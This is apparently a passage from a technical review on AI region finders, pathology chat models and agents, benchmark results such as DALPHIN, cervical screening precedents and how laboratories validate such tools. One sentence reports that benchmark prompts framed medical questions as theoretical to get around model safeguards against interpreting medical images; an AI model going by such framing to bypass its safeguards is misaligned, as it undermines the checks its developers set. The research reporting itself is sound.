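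Two trainee neuropathologists quickly marked tumour on 250 slides without trying to trace all of it. For each slide, the researchers put the tiles inside the marks into one bag and the remaining tiles into another, and they trained a model to tell the two kinds of bag apart. In cross-validation, the model gave a marked bag a higher score than an unmarked one about 97% of the time (AUROC 0.97), although some unmarked bags must have contained tumour that the trainees had skipped.

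On 18 slides from outside the training set, the model's regions had a mean Dice score of 0.743 against detailed tumour maps. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues call this a prospective evaluation in their abstract, but in the body of the paper they describe it as validation on external slides and give no prospective design. They also report the spread as ±0.077 in the abstract and ±0.162 in the body. Both figures could be right, because a standard deviation of 0.162 across 18 slides would give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.08 around the mean. The larger figure matters more to someone with a single slide to sample, since it suggests that some slides scored well below 0.6.

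A neuropathologist also graded the maps for all the external cases and found that 95% highlighted only or mainly tumour. The grader was one of the two people who had marked the training slides, so this was not an independent check. The grades measured how much of the highlighted tissue was tumour, so a map could get the top grade while leaving out most of the tumour. That is acceptable for placing a punch but would not be for detecting cancer.

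The most relevant test was also the smallest, with four additional cases. In each, the researchers took one punch from tissue that the model had selected and one from tissue that it had rejected. All four selected punches gave a correct molecular classification. Of the rejected ones, one gave no usable score, two gave poorer data and one was just as good. This is encouraging, but a pathologist wouldn't normally punch the rejected tissue, so a laboratory needs a comparison with the spot that a pathologist would have chosen.

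### Learning from where pathologists looked

Developers can also train region finders on viewing logs. *Robust ROI Detection in Whole Slide Images Guided by Pathologists’ Viewing Patterns* used logs from 172 skin biopsies. About five community pathologists and one member of an expert panel had read each case. The researchers excluded any reading that was more than one diagnostic class away from the panel's diagnosis. They then coloured each pixel by how long it had been on screen at magnifications above 5×, and trained networks to reproduce this heat map from the tissue image alone.

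They tested the networks on 35 further slides. Pathologists had dwelt on 27% of the pixels that the best network highlighted (precision 0.27), and it highlighted 53% of the pixels that they had dwelt on (recall 0.53). The overlap between the network's map and the pathologists' map covered 20% of their combined area. This was a clear improvement on an earlier method based on colour and texture, which had a precision of only 0.08 and a recall of 0.42 on the same slides.

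The low precision is partly due to how the target was defined. The researchers argue that many "false" highlights were important-looking areas where the pathologists happened not to linger. Three dermatopathologists judged the heat maps favourably, though all three were co-authors.

Viewing time is also a doubtful proxy for disease. Pathologists linger on confusing tissue as well as diagnostic tissue, and in the eye-tracking study of breast biopsies they often looked at the critical region and then marked a different one. The expert panel's rectangles would have been a stricter test, but the published precision and recall are based on viewing time. A model trained this way may help direct a trainee's attention, but there is little reason to trust it to decide which tissue a pathologist can skip.

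The heat map did help a second model, which sorted the biopsies into four diagnostic classes. The model's F1 score rose from 0.59 to 0.63 when it received the heat map along with the slide.

### Agents that zoom and pan

The newest region finders are language models that operate a slide viewer. Buckley and colleagues built one called GIANT, short for Gigapixel Image Agent for Navigating Tissue. It uses a general-purpose model, GPT-5 in the main experiments, with no extra training. The model receives a question and a thumbnail of the slide with coordinates along its edges, then writes its reasoning and the coordinates of a rectangle to inspect. The software cuts out that rectangle and returns it as an image about 1,000 pixels long, and the model chooses again. It has to answer after at most 20 steps.

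To test whether the choice of region mattered, the researchers ran the same system with a tool that returned random areas of tissue instead of the ones the model selected. They also gave GPT-5 the question without any image.

| Test | Chosen regions | Random regions | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the cancer, from 30 types | 32.3% | 26.5% | 2.3% |
| Name the healthy organ, from 20 | 54.1% | 49.4% | 6.2% |
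| Grade a prostate slide, from six classes | 23.4% | 19.5% | 5.3% |
| Questions generated from pathology reports | 58.0% | 52.5% | 54.0% |
| Questions written by pathologists | 57.0% | 54.7% | 45.3% |

Chosen regions did better than random ones in all five comparisons, by 2 to 6 percentage points. Each score has a standard error of roughly 2 to 5 points, so no single difference is convincing, but the consistency counts for something. A pathologist also compared the two sets of regions for 50 slides without knowing which were which, and preferred GIANT's choice for 24, the random regions for 7 and neither for 19. So the model does choose regions somewhat better than chance. On the first three tests, though, most of the improvement over having no picture came from seeing any tissue at all, and on the generated questions random tissue was no better than no picture.

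The absolute scores are also low. TITAN, a specialised model that summarises all the tiles on a slide, named 88.8% of the same cancers, so a trained slide model was by far the better choice for a fixed list of diagnoses. TITAN did worse than GIANT on the pathologists' questions (43.8%), which it was not designed to answer.

A pathologist also read 28 of GIANT's written explanations and found that it tended to settle on a diagnosis early and reinterpret later evidence to fit. In one test, giving GIANT a specialised pathology model to consult made this worse. GIANT's accuracy on the 30 cancers dropped to 18.6%, and in some cases it proposed a wrong diagnosis and then used the second model to confirm it.

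Chen, Weishaupt and colleagues built SlideSeek, in which a supervising model plans the search from the slide's thumbnail. Several explorer models inspect the areas it assigns, and PathChat+, a specialised pathology model, describes what they find. When the supervising model decides that it has enough evidence, it sends up to ten regions to PathChat+ for a diagnosis.

The researchers tested SlideSeek on 150 slides covering 52 kinds of tumour, and it viewed an average of 47 regions per slide. It reported high confidence in 127 cases and got 82.7% of them right, compared with 65.2% of the other 23. Overall, it got 120 of 150 right, or 80%, the same accuracy PathChat+ achieved on regions that experts had selected. SlideSeek was right more often when its confidence was high, but 22 of its 30 errors were in high-confidence cases. Using its confidence to decide which cases to defer to an expert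 would depend on whether a laboratory can set a useful threshold.

This is the best evidence here that an automatic search can match an expert's choice of region. An important limit is that every slide contained a tumour, so the test can't show how SlideSeek behaves on benign tissue. A tumour big enough to be the subject of a teaching-style slide is also easier to find than a small focus in one of 12 cores. Chen, Weishaupt and colleagues leave cases with many blocks and sections to future work.

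*PathAgent* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives the pathologist a part in the search. It combines three existing models. One ranks tiles by how well they match the question, another describes the top tiles in words, and a language model decides whether to answer, zoom in or look elsewhere. On a set of breast cancer questions, accuracy fell from 54.7% to 45.0% when the researchers replaced the ranking with random tiles. On another set, accuracy peaked when the first round included 10% of the slide's tiles and declined as more were added, probably because irrelevant descriptions crowded out the useful ones.

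A pathologist can step in at any point to select a region, change the magnification or correct a description. Chen, Cai and colleagues report that accuracy rose and the system needed fewer rounds as pathologists intervened more often. They show this in a chart, but the main text doesn't give figures or say how many pathologists and cases the experiment included. A pathologist who adds missing information may also be giving the system part of the answer, so the experiment suggests that correction works but doesn't show how much of the gain came from better regions.

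Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EviPathBench*, tested search and interpretation separately. Ten pathologists marked the route to a diagnosis on 1,822 slides, from a broad area at low magnification down to individual cells, and described what they saw at each level. Given these written findings, the best models picked the right conclusion from four options more than 93% of the time, close to the 96.6% of human experts. The models were poor at finding the tissue. When they had to place a box of the correct size on the tissue that matched a description, the best average overlap was below 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the two higher magnifications, putting the box in the middle of the search area scored 0.25 and 0.28.

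The models did better when software controlled the search and they only scored tiles. On 190 breast cancer slides, the software kept the six highest-scoring tiles at low magnification, then the top three inside each of those, then the top two inside each of those. With the best model, Gemini-3-Flash, the search retained 52% of all tumour tiles after the first step, 18% after the second and 2% after the third.

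The last figure is less worrying than it looks, because the schedule keeps at most 36 tiles at the highest magnification (6 × 3 × 2) and a large tumour can fill thousands. In a subset of 45 slides, even a perfect scorer would have kept only 3% of the tumour tiles, and a pathologist doesn't need to see them all to diagnose cancer. The greater risk is in the first round, which keeps only six tiles. If the only lesion is in the tile ranked seventh at low magnification, the software never zooms in on it.

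These searches also took 21 to 47 minutes per slide with the two commercial models that Liao and colleagues timed, as long as a pathologist may spend on a whole prostate case. Developers have since released stronger models than any in these experiments, so the scores probably understate what an agent can do now. The 36-tile limit would still apply to a better model.

### How false alarms multiply

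A region finder makes a decision about every tile, so an error rate that sounds tiny can be a serious problem. Suppose that a benign slide has 2,000 tiles and that the model correctly ignores 99.9% of benign tiles. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on the slide is:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.86, or about 86%

To keep false alarms to 5% of benign slides, the model would need a specificity of about 99.997% per tile, or one error in every 39,000 tiles. At that 5% rate per slide, 46% of benign cases with 12 slides would still have at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹²).

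Real errors aren't independent, because one fold or patch of inflammation can cause false positives in a group of neighbouring tiles. At 99.9% specificity, the model averages two false-positive tiles per slide. If these came in clumps of ten, there would be an average of one clump per five slides. About 18% of benign slides would then have a false alarm, far fewer than the 86% expected if errors were independent, but each alarm would be bigger and more convincing.

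Merging can remove isolated errors. If the software ignores any tile without a high-scoring neighbour, a false alarm requires two independent errors side by side. A grid of 2,000 tiles has roughly 4,000 neighbouring pairs, and the chance that both tiles in a pair are wrong is one in a million, so only about 0.4% of benign slides would produce a false alarm. But the rule doesn't remove clumps of errors, and it discards any lesion that fits inside one tile. A tile of 224 pixels at half a micrometre per pixel is 112 micrometres wide, which is large enough to hold a small malignant gland.

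Multiple instance learning avoids part of the problem by making one prediction per slide, so developers can measure and adjust the per-slide false-alarm rate directly. The problem returns if the laboratory uses the attention map to raise alarms tile by tile.

Another solution is to stop raising alarms and always show the same number of regions. The pathologist then expects most of them to be normal and has a fixed amount to read. Cervical screening laboratories have worked this way for more than 20 years.

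### The precedent in cervical screening

In a Pap test, a clinician collects cells from the cervix, and laboratory screeners called cytotechnologists look for signs of cancer or the changes that precede it. They search large numbers of slides on which nearly everything is normal. *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* describes how manufacturers automated this search, with some machines that screen slides without a person and others that select cells for a person to examine.

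The ThinPrep Imaging System is an interactive system. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it on 6 June 2003, according to the copy of the approval summary in Innolitics' *THINPREP (R) IMAGING SYSTEM*. The imager scans the slide and picks 22 fields of view, and a motorised microscope shows each one to the cytotechnologist. According to the approval documents held by the FDA, the cytotechnologist can complete the report if all 22 fields are normal, but must review the entire slide if any field contains an abnormality.

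The FDA documents for a later model, the ThinPrep Integrated Imager, also specify 22 fields. In its manual, the manufacturer, Hologic (2023), requires a cytotechnologist or pathologist to examine the selected fields on every slide, so the machine never reports a slide by itself.

AutoPap, an automated Pap smear screener, identified up to 25% of successfully processed slides as needing no further review and at least 15% as needing a second manual review, according to the copy of its FDA record on beudamed, a device database. Laboratories weren't allowed to use it on slides they had designated high risk. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reported that the approval followed a study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, in which AutoPap was more accurate overall than existing practice. Its successor, FocalPoint, kept the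 "no further review" category and added a selection of fields for a person to examine.

The most rigorous test of both ideas came from Manchester, England. In *MAVARIC*, Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues randomly assigned samples to manual reading alone or to both manual and automation-assisted reading, using the ThinPrep and FocalPoint systems. The trial included more than 73,000 samples and measured the detection of CIN2+, meaning precancerous change of at least moderate grade, which pathologists confirmed in tissue.

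Assisted reading was 60% to 80% more productive than manual reading, but its sensitivity was 6.3 percentage points lower, a relative decrease of 8%. If manual reading found 790 of 1,000 such lesions, assisted reading would find about 727. Kitchener and colleagues concluded that introducing assisted reading was not justified at the time.

The overall figure doesn't separate two possible causes. The machine may have left abnormal cells out of its fields, or the cytotechnologist may have missed cells inside those fields while reading faster. A laboratory would need better ranking to fix the first and slower reading or better training to fix the second. Anyone evaluating a region finder for tissue should therefore record whether each missed lesion was inside a selected region.

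The machine did better at releasing slides without human review than at selecting fields for people to examine. In routine screening samples, releasing the slides marked "no further review" would have missed fewer than 1% of the CIN2+ lesions. To release slides, the machine only has to recognise the most clearly normal ones and can leave every doubtful slide to a person, whereas its selection of fields affects how people read all the other slides, including the difficult ones.

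Results with newer AI look better. *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening* covers about 0.7 million women and reports higher sensitivity for CIN2+ with AI assistance than with manual reading. Cytologists also confirmed more than 99% of the results that the AI had called normal. This is less useful evidence than the higher sensitivity, because if only 1% of women in a screening programme had abnormal cells, a program that called every sample normal would be right 99% of the time. The higher sensitivity suggests that MAVARIC's loss of sensitivity was due to the systems and working methods of its time.

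Current digital systems also let the screener go straight from a suspicious cell to its surroundings, without putting the glass slide back under a microscope. The FDA has a product category for these systems, which scan the Pap slide, use AI to find "objects of interest" and show them on a monitor together with the whole-slide image.

The precedent applies only partly to tissue. Modern Pap tests spread a mixed suspension of cells across the slide, so abnormal cells tend to appear in several places and the software has several chances to include one in its 22 fields. A small cancer in a biopsy stays in one place, and if the software ranks that place 23rd, the selected fields may contain no cancer.

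### What to require of a region finder

A laboratory that wants software to choose regions should ask for four things before relying on it:

1. **Recall of small lesions, counted lesion by lesion.** Dice scores hide this. If a slide has a tumour of 99 mm² and a separate focus of 1 mm², a model that outlines the first perfectly and misses the second still scores 0.995. The developer should report the share of lesions found in each size band. If the software misses none of 300 small lesions, the laboratory can be about 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 1%.

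2. **A visible result for tissue that the software couldn't assess.** Folds, blur, ink and failed tissue detection should produce a message and send the slide to a person. A low relevance score is the wrong output, because it looks the same as normal tissue. The test set should include the slides that researchers usually drop.

3. **An account of the whole case.** The software should list every slide in the case, with the regions it selected or the reason it selected none. Its developer should give the false-alarm rate per benign case as well as per slide, and the ranking should reserve places for different slides and separate areas so that one large tumour can't take them all.

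4. **A written rule for when a person must view the whole slide.** The ThinPrep rule, a full review after any abnormal field, is a sensible minimum. Tissue needs more triggers: a failed quality check, a selected region that doesn't explain the clinical findings, or a grade that depends on the proportions of different patterns. A slide with no suspicious regions needs a full review too, unless the tool has authorisation to release slides and the laboratory has measured how many cancers it would release with them.

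## Testing accuracy on regions, slides and cases

Most published accuracy figures for region classifiers come from regions that experts selected, and a model that does well on these can do much worse in routine work. A laboratory therefore needs to know how the developers built their test and then run its own.

### Why scores on selected regions run high

An expert who selects the regions has already done part of the diagnostic work, and models score higher when people do more of that work. In the benchmark by Liao and colleagues, the best models exceeded 93% when given pathologists' written findings, but the top score was only 63.5% when models had to match an image of a region to one of four findings. Pathologists scored 93.6% on the matching task. The gap between the models' scores is large, but it doesn't measure the value of the help exactly because the two tasks differ in other ways.

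Test sets also tend to leave out ambiguous tissue. For DALPHIN, Lems and colleagues accepted only cases with a characteristic appearance that a pathologist could diagnose from routine stains alone. Saraf and colleagues left out prostate slides with too little tissue, heavy folds or large blurred areas. These rules help researchers get answers they can trust, but they exclude the kind of tissue on which pathologists are most likely to want a second opinion. Statisticians call the resulting distortion spectrum bias.

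Many tests also list the possible answers. A list of ten diagnoses rules out every other disease and guarantees that the right one is included. In a pathology laboratory, the lesion may be something that such a list omits.

Finally, disease is usually more common in test sets than in practice. In DALPHIN, 232 of the 300 cases (77%) were neoplasms, meaning benign or malignant growths, and 73% of Saraf and colleagues' slides were malignant. The DALPHIN instructions also told every model that the images contained a lesion, so the results don't measure how often the models would report disease in normal tissue.

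These effects can add up. Suppose that a model classifies 90% of clear-cut lesions correctly but only 60% of ambiguous ones. It would score 90% on a test with only clear-cut lesions. If three in ten lesions in the laboratory are ambiguous, its accuracy on the selected regions falls to 81%. If pathologists select the lesion in nine cases out of ten, they and the model together classify 73% of lesions correctly.

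### PathChat and the limits of multiple choice

PathChat, from a group at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, was an early chat model for pathology. According to *A multimodal generative AI copilot for human pathology* (2024), its developers started with an image model trained on over 100 million small images from more than 100,000 slides. They connected it to a language model with 13 billion parameters and trained the combination on more than 450,000 instructions.

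In *A Foundational Multimodal Vision Language AI Assistant for Human Pathology*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe how they tested an earlier version of the assistant. A pathologist selected regions from slides and listed ten possible diagnoses for each organ. Each list included the correct answers to all the questions about that organ, along with other fairly common diagnoses.

*The role of artificial intelligence-based foundation models and "copilots" in cancer pathology* (2025) reports that the 2024 version scored 78.1% on a larger test of 105 questions when given only the image, and 89.5% when also given clinical information. Guessing among the ten options would score about 10%. The model answered 12 more questions correctly with the clinical information, but some of those answers may owe little to the image, because a patient's age and scan results can rule out several options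 before anyone looks at the tissue. A laboratory that plans to give a model only the image should therefore expect accuracy closer to the lower score, even on regions as clear as these.

Multiple-choice tests can also hide unstable answers. In *CaseScope*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 32 models several views of one lesion and asked them to choose among ten diagnoses. The options nearly always included the disease's classic look-alike, if it had one. The team then repeated each question with the options in ten different orders.

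| | Best score on a single pass | Best score when all ten orders must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary models | 78.3% | 61.7% |
| Open models | 50.6% | 17.9% |

The all-ten rule is strict. A model with an independent 95% chance of being right on each pass would get all ten right only 60% of the time. Still, the order of a menu has nothing to do with the tissue, and a pathologist would expect the same region to get the same diagnosis every time. When the models were wrong, they tended to choose the look-alike, which is the mistake a pathologist is most likely to need help avoiding.

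Chen and colleagues gave PathChat's successor, PathChat+, a harder test with no list of answers to choose from. They showed it several marked regions from each of the 150 tumour slides that they also used to test SlideSeek, along with basic information such as the tissue site and the patient's sex, and asked for a main diagnosis and two alternatives. The main diagnosis was right for 80.0% of slides, compared with 72% for PathChat, and one of the three was right for 93.3%. For 20 of the 30 slides where the main diagnosis was wrong, one of the alternatives was right. These alternatives could help a pathologist decide which extra stains to order.

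As with SlideSeek, the test included only tumours. The developers also built it themselves, and one pathologist judged whether the answers were correct.

### DALPHIN: three models and 31 pathologists

DALPHIN covers a wider range of disease and compares the models with people. Its 300 cases come from the Netherlands, Lithuania, Spain, the Czech Republic, South Korea and Portugal. They include 1,236 images and 130 diagnoses, 41 of which aren't neoplasms. Lems and colleagues published the images and questions but kept the answers secret so developers can't train future models on them.

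The 31 pathologists came from ten countries, and seven of them were still in training. None read the full set. For each of 115 cases, an expert and three non-experts gave answers. The experts had more than ten years' experience in the relevant subspecialty, and the non-experts were trainees or recently qualified pathologists working mainly in other areas. Two readers of intermediate experience also read 60 of these cases. All the readers could consult textbooks but not AI.

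Lems and colleagues ran two general-purpose models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5, in September 2025. The developers of PathChat+ ran their own model. The table shows the results for the cases that pathologists also read. Some tasks didn't apply to every case.

| Task | Measure | PathChat+ | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the organ or tissue | Score with part marks | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
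| Say whether there is a neoplasm | F1 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Classify its behaviour, such as benign or malignant | Cohen's kappa | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Name the lesion | Text similarity | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Answer a multiple-choice question about the case | Accuracy | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Answer an open question about the case | Text similarity | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

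PathChat+ did not differ statistically significantly from the experts on four of the six tasks: detecting neoplasms, classifying their behaviour, naming the lesion and answering multiple-choice questions. The same was true of Gemini on two tasks (classifying behaviour and answering open questions) and of GPT-5 on one (multiple choice).

PathChat+ scored almost eight percentage points below the experts on multiple choice, and 115 questions are too few to tell whether a gap of that size is real. These results therefore don't prove that the models are as good as experts. To show that, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a gap they would tolerate, then test enough cases to rule out a larger one.

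For the text-similarity scores, a language program compared each answer with the reference and estimated how close they were in meaning, so a score of 0.86 doesn't mean that 86% of the diagnoses were right. "Ductal carcinoma in situ" and "invasive ductal carcinoma" share most of their words but can lead to different treatment. Lems and colleagues acknowledge that these measures may miss such distinctions. The ranking of the models is probably sound, since PathChat+ led on all eight text measures for this task, but the scores don't measure how often each model names the wrong disease.

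### Overcalling, undercalling and rare cancers

The models differed in the kinds of mistake they made. These counts, worked out from the published rates, cover all 300 cases:

| Mistake | PathChat+ | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw a neoplasm where there was none (68 cases) | 10 | 34 | 9 |
| Missed a neoplasm (232 cases) | 5 | 3 | 56 |
| Called a benign neoplasm malignant (56 cases) | 9 | 11 | 6 |
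| Called a malignant neoplasm benign (158 cases) | 17 | 14 | 53 |

Gemini tended to overcall malignancy, while GPT-5 tended to undercall it and labelled a third of the malignant tumours benign. GPT-5's mistakes are more dangerous in a tool meant to catch cancer, but Gemini's would cause many unnecessary stains and second opinions. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, so these patterns may no longer hold.

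Much of this does not show in the F1 score, which combines the share of neoplasms that a model finds with the share of its "neoplasm" answers that are right. F1 does not count correctly recognised non-neoplastic cases. Gemini scored 0.93 on the 300 cases despite being wrong about half of the non-neoplastic ones. A program that always answered "neoplasm" would score 0.87, which is more than GPT-5's 0.84.

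Gemini's overcalling of neoplasms would also be more obvious where they are less common. In DALPHIN, 87% of its "neoplasm" answers were right. If only one case in ten were a neoplasm and its error rates stayed the same, that share would fall to 18%.

Small hospitals might particularly want help with rare cancers, which their pathologists seldom see. Lems and colleagues define these as cancers with fewer than six new cases per 100,000 people a year. Across the full set, PathChat+ had a text similarity of 0.93 for common cancers and 0.83 for rare ones. On the 33 rare cancers that pathologists also read, experts scored 0.96, PathChat+ 0.88, Gemini and the non-experts 0.80, and GPT-5 0.68. PathChat+ might therefore help a non-expert, but the researchers treated this comparison as exploratory and did no significance tests on it.

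### How the models expressed uncertainty

The question about a neoplasm's behaviour had four possible answers: benign, uncertain, in situ and malignant. "Uncertain" is a formal category for tumours whose behaviour is hard to predict, so it doesn't mean the reader is unsure. Even so, when pathologists were wrong about a benign or malignant tumour, they more often chose one of the two middle categories, while the models more often confused benign with malignant.

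PathChat+ never answered "in situ" or "uncertain", the two middle categories, so it misclassified all ten tumours that belonged there. Gemini gave those answers 13 and 16 times, and GPT-5 gave them 6 and 15 times. Ten tumours are too few to show whether the two general models used these categories well. A laboratory that sees many borderline tumours should test PathChat+ separately on these before using it.

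Some pathologists said they were unsure. When asked whether there was a neoplasm, non-experts gave this answer seven times, and the researchers replaced each with a random guess. The models always gave a definite answer to this question, but their instructions asked for one short answer and described the question as theoretical, to get around safeguards that might make a model refuse to interpret medical images. The benchmark therefore gives little information about whether a model can identify its own likely errors.

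Scoring rules can reward a model for guessing. When Lu and colleagues tested GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, it answered only 12 of 23 questions that came without clinical information, and they counted the refusals as errors. That is reasonable in an exam, but a clinical tool usually does less harm by passing a difficult case to a pathologist than by giving a confident wrong answer.

An early mistake could also affect later answers. The models normally answered all the questions about a case in one conversation, and both general models did better on multiple choice when each question started a new conversation. In one case, both misdiagnosed a sun-damaged patch of skin (actinic keratosis) and then declined to answer a question about it because the question didn't fit their diagnosis.

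### Who decides the right answer

Disagreement between pathologists also limits what these scores can show. Saraf and colleagues cite a central review of 96 prostate biopsies in which reviewers fully agreed with the original reports for only 72% of the biopsies. If the reference diagnoses are wrong in 5% of cases, a perfect model will score 95%, while a model that has learned the reference panel's mistakes could score 100%.

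The pathologist who wrote the reference answers for a DALPHIN case had the full slides, the clinical information and any further test results, so the answers are more reliable than ones based on the images alone. But some of the expert and model answers counted as errors may be reasonable disagreements with that pathologist.

Saraf and colleagues used a stronger procedure in one respect. Two specialists in urological pathology read every slide separately, without seeing the AI's output, and settled their disagreements by discussion. They didn't use immunohistochemistry, though, so both could have made the same mistake about a small group of suspicious glands.

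It matters that the specialists hadn't seen the model's output, because seeing it can inflate the measured accuracy. Suppose that 100 slides contain cancer and the model flags 90 of them. A panel that reads the slides independently and finds all 100 cancers will measure a sensitivity of 90%. If the panel instead sees the model's output and wrongly accepts its "benign" result for four of the ten missed cancers, the reference will omit those four. The measured sensitivity will then be 94% (90 of 96).

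A panel can introduce a similar bias by rechecking only the cases where the model disagrees with the original diagnosis. If the only options are cancer and benign, every correction changes the reference to match the model, so the model's measured accuracy can rise but not fall. If both the model and the original diagnosis are wrong, the error stays in the reference. To avoid this bias, the panel should also recheck a random sample of the cases where the two agree.

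The same problem can arise when AI helps to prepare a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to look for doubtful labels in their 436 teaching cases. It flagged 64 for a pathologist to recheck, and the other 372 kept the diagnosis the hospital had filed them under. If the screening model and a tested model tend to make the same mistake, a wrong label could pass the check, and the tested model's matching wrong answer would then be marked correct.

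### Testing the tool in your own laboratory

Even a good published test can't show how a model will perform on a laboratory's own slides. The proprietary models in CaseScope scored 13 percentage points lower on the same diseases when the images came from published atlases instead of the teaching collection. The atlas cases also had fewer images each, so the source of the images may not explain the whole drop. Saraf and colleagues used a single scanner and warn that their results may not hold for other scanners.

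Before using a tool, a laboratory should run a local validation, a test on its own cases under routine conditions. The best starting point is a consecutive series, which includes every eligible case from a fixed period, even the faint, crushed and badly stained ones. If staff have to exclude a case, they should record why. The series should cover every scanner and staining machine the laboratory will use with the tool. Scanning some slides on two scanners will show whether the scanner changes the tool's answer.

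The laboratory's own pathologists should choose the regions before they know the final diagnosis, using the routine selection protocol. A cancer outside all the selected regions counts as a miss for the pathologist and tool together, and the laboratory should report such misses separately from the model's own errors.

Several people should also choose regions on the same slides, since the HER2 comparison showed that a different choice can change the result. A laboratory could ask three pathologists to select regions independently on 50 slides and report how often the model gives the same answer for all three selections. Where the answers differ, someone should check whether the pathologists chose different tissue or a slight shift of the box changed the model's answer.

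The unit of measurement should match how the laboratory will use the tool. Saraf and colleagues included no more than two slides from any biopsy, so they measured accuracy per slide. Their tool wrongly flagged three of 41 benign slides (7.3%). At that rate, a benign case with 12 slides would have about a 60% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent.

A good overall result can hide a poor one in an important subgroup. Saraf and colleagues' tool detected all 109 malignant slides, but only four of these were Grade Group 1. Detecting all four is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 53% for that grade. Before testing, the laboratory should list the subgroups that matter, such as small cancers, treated patients, rare tumour types and slides from each referring hospital, then collect extra cases for any subgroup that has too few.

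A laboratory should also set its acceptance limits before testing and state which slides or cases each percentage is calculated from. Saraf and colleagues set a limit for false positives of 5% of all cases, and they report that their result of 7.3% slightly exceeded it. But the 7.3% is a share of the benign slides only. The three false positives were 2% of all 150 slides, well within the limit. A laboratory that doesn't specify this beforehand could later pick whichever figure lets the tool pass.

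The model's version, its settings and the wording of any instructions have to stay fixed during the test. In a pilot for DALPHIN, models focused on tumours unless the instructions stated that a lesion might not be a neoplasm. If the version, settings or wording changes later, the model needs a new check as part of monitoring in routine use. Local validation can't show whether pathologists make better decisions with the tool. That requires a study of pathologists working with and without it.

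### How many cancers are enough

If a tool misses a share p of cancers, and the cancers are independent of each other, the chance of seeing no misses among n cancers is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a perfect result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A laboratory that tests 60 cancers and sees no misses can't rule out a miss rate as high as 4.9%, or nearly one in 20. The tool tested by Saraf and colleagues missed none of 109 malignant slides, so its miss rate could still be as high as 2.7%. The majority verdict of 11 pathologists reading without AI missed two of the same slides, which is too small a difference to show that the tool is better than they are.

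Every miss increases the number of cancers that the laboratory needs:

| Miss rate to rule out | Cancers needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The laboratory has to choose the number of cases before it sees the results. If it keeps adding cases until the tool passes, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

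A good tool can also fail a small test. If the true miss rate is 0.5%, the tool has a 22% chance of detecting all 299 cancers in a test (0.995²⁹⁹). A laboratory that requires a limit of 1% should plan for more cases and decide in advance how many misses it will allow.

If one case in five contains cancer, the laboratory would need about 1,500 consecutive cases to find 300 cancers. It can save time by adding cancers from its archive to measure the miss rate, and using only the consecutive cases to measure false alarms. It should take the archived cancers in date order, because a pathologist who picks them by hand will probably remember the clearest examples.

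Several regions from one patient are worth less than the same number from different patients, because they tend to look alike. Suppose that a laboratory tests ten regions from each of 30 patients, and that results within a patient have a correlation of 0.5. The 300 regions then carry about as much information as 55 independent ones:

300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55

### The 60-case rule covers the screen, not the algorithm

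A laboratory may already have completed a validation with 60 cases when it moved from microscopes to screens. According to *What's new in digital and computational pathology 2026* (Sevim, Hajar and Sonawane, 2026), the College of American Pathologists recommends that laboratories validate this change with at least 60 cases, and that diagnoses from the digital images agree with those from the glass slides more than 95% of the time.

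That test measures whether pathologists can read a scan as well as they read glass slides. It involves no algorithm, so passing it doesn't show that a region classifier is correct, or that two pathologists would choose the same region. A laboratory should ask its accrediting body what it currently requires for algorithms and handle those requirements separately.

The number 60 is also a poor guide to how many cases are needed to test an algorithm. To exceed 95% agreement, the pathologists must agree with the glass diagnosis in at least 58 of 60 cases, but two disagreements in 60 are still compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 10%. If a laboratory tested a classifier on the same 60 cases and only half contained cancer, the classifier could detect all 30 cancers and still have a true miss rate of up to 9.5%.

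## Deciding when the model should defer to a pathologist

A region classifier that passes its accuracy tests will still misclassify some regions. The aim of deferral is to predict which ones, so that a laboratory can leave them to pathologists and use the model only where its answers are reliable. But the word "deferral" covers three acts with very different risks.

The mildest option is to withhold the model's suggestion. The software shows no diagnosis for the region, and the pathologist reads it unaided. A laboratory can also refer the case to a subspecialist, such as a urological pathologist, which takes an expert's time and may delay the report by days. The riskiest option is to let the model's answer replace a human read in every case that it doesn't defer. AutoPap did this in cervical screening when it released slides that nobody looked at.

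By the time a region classifier runs, a pathologist has already searched the slide and drawn a box around the region, so deferral usually means withholding the model's output or referring the case. Much of the research is about replacing the pathologist, and the workload reductions it reports don't apply to a tool that only works after a pathologist has looked at the slide.

### Counting everyone's errors

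Suppose that a model classifies 1,000 regions and gets 80 wrong. The laboratory then makes it defer the 200 regions on which it is least confident. The model gets 20 of the other 800 wrong, so 60 of its 80 errors were among the deferred regions. Whether deferral has helped depends on how well pathologists read those 200:

| | Regions | Errors with no deferral | Errors if pathologists read them fairly well | Errors if they read them badly |
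|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers | 800 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Model defers | 200 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 80 | 50 | 90 |

Deferral reduces the total only if pathologists get fewer than 60 of the 200 regions wrong. Their error rate could be as high as 30%, because these are the hardest regions and people often struggle with the same ones as the model. In the digiPATH readings, for example, pathologists often disagreed with the expert panel about atypia.

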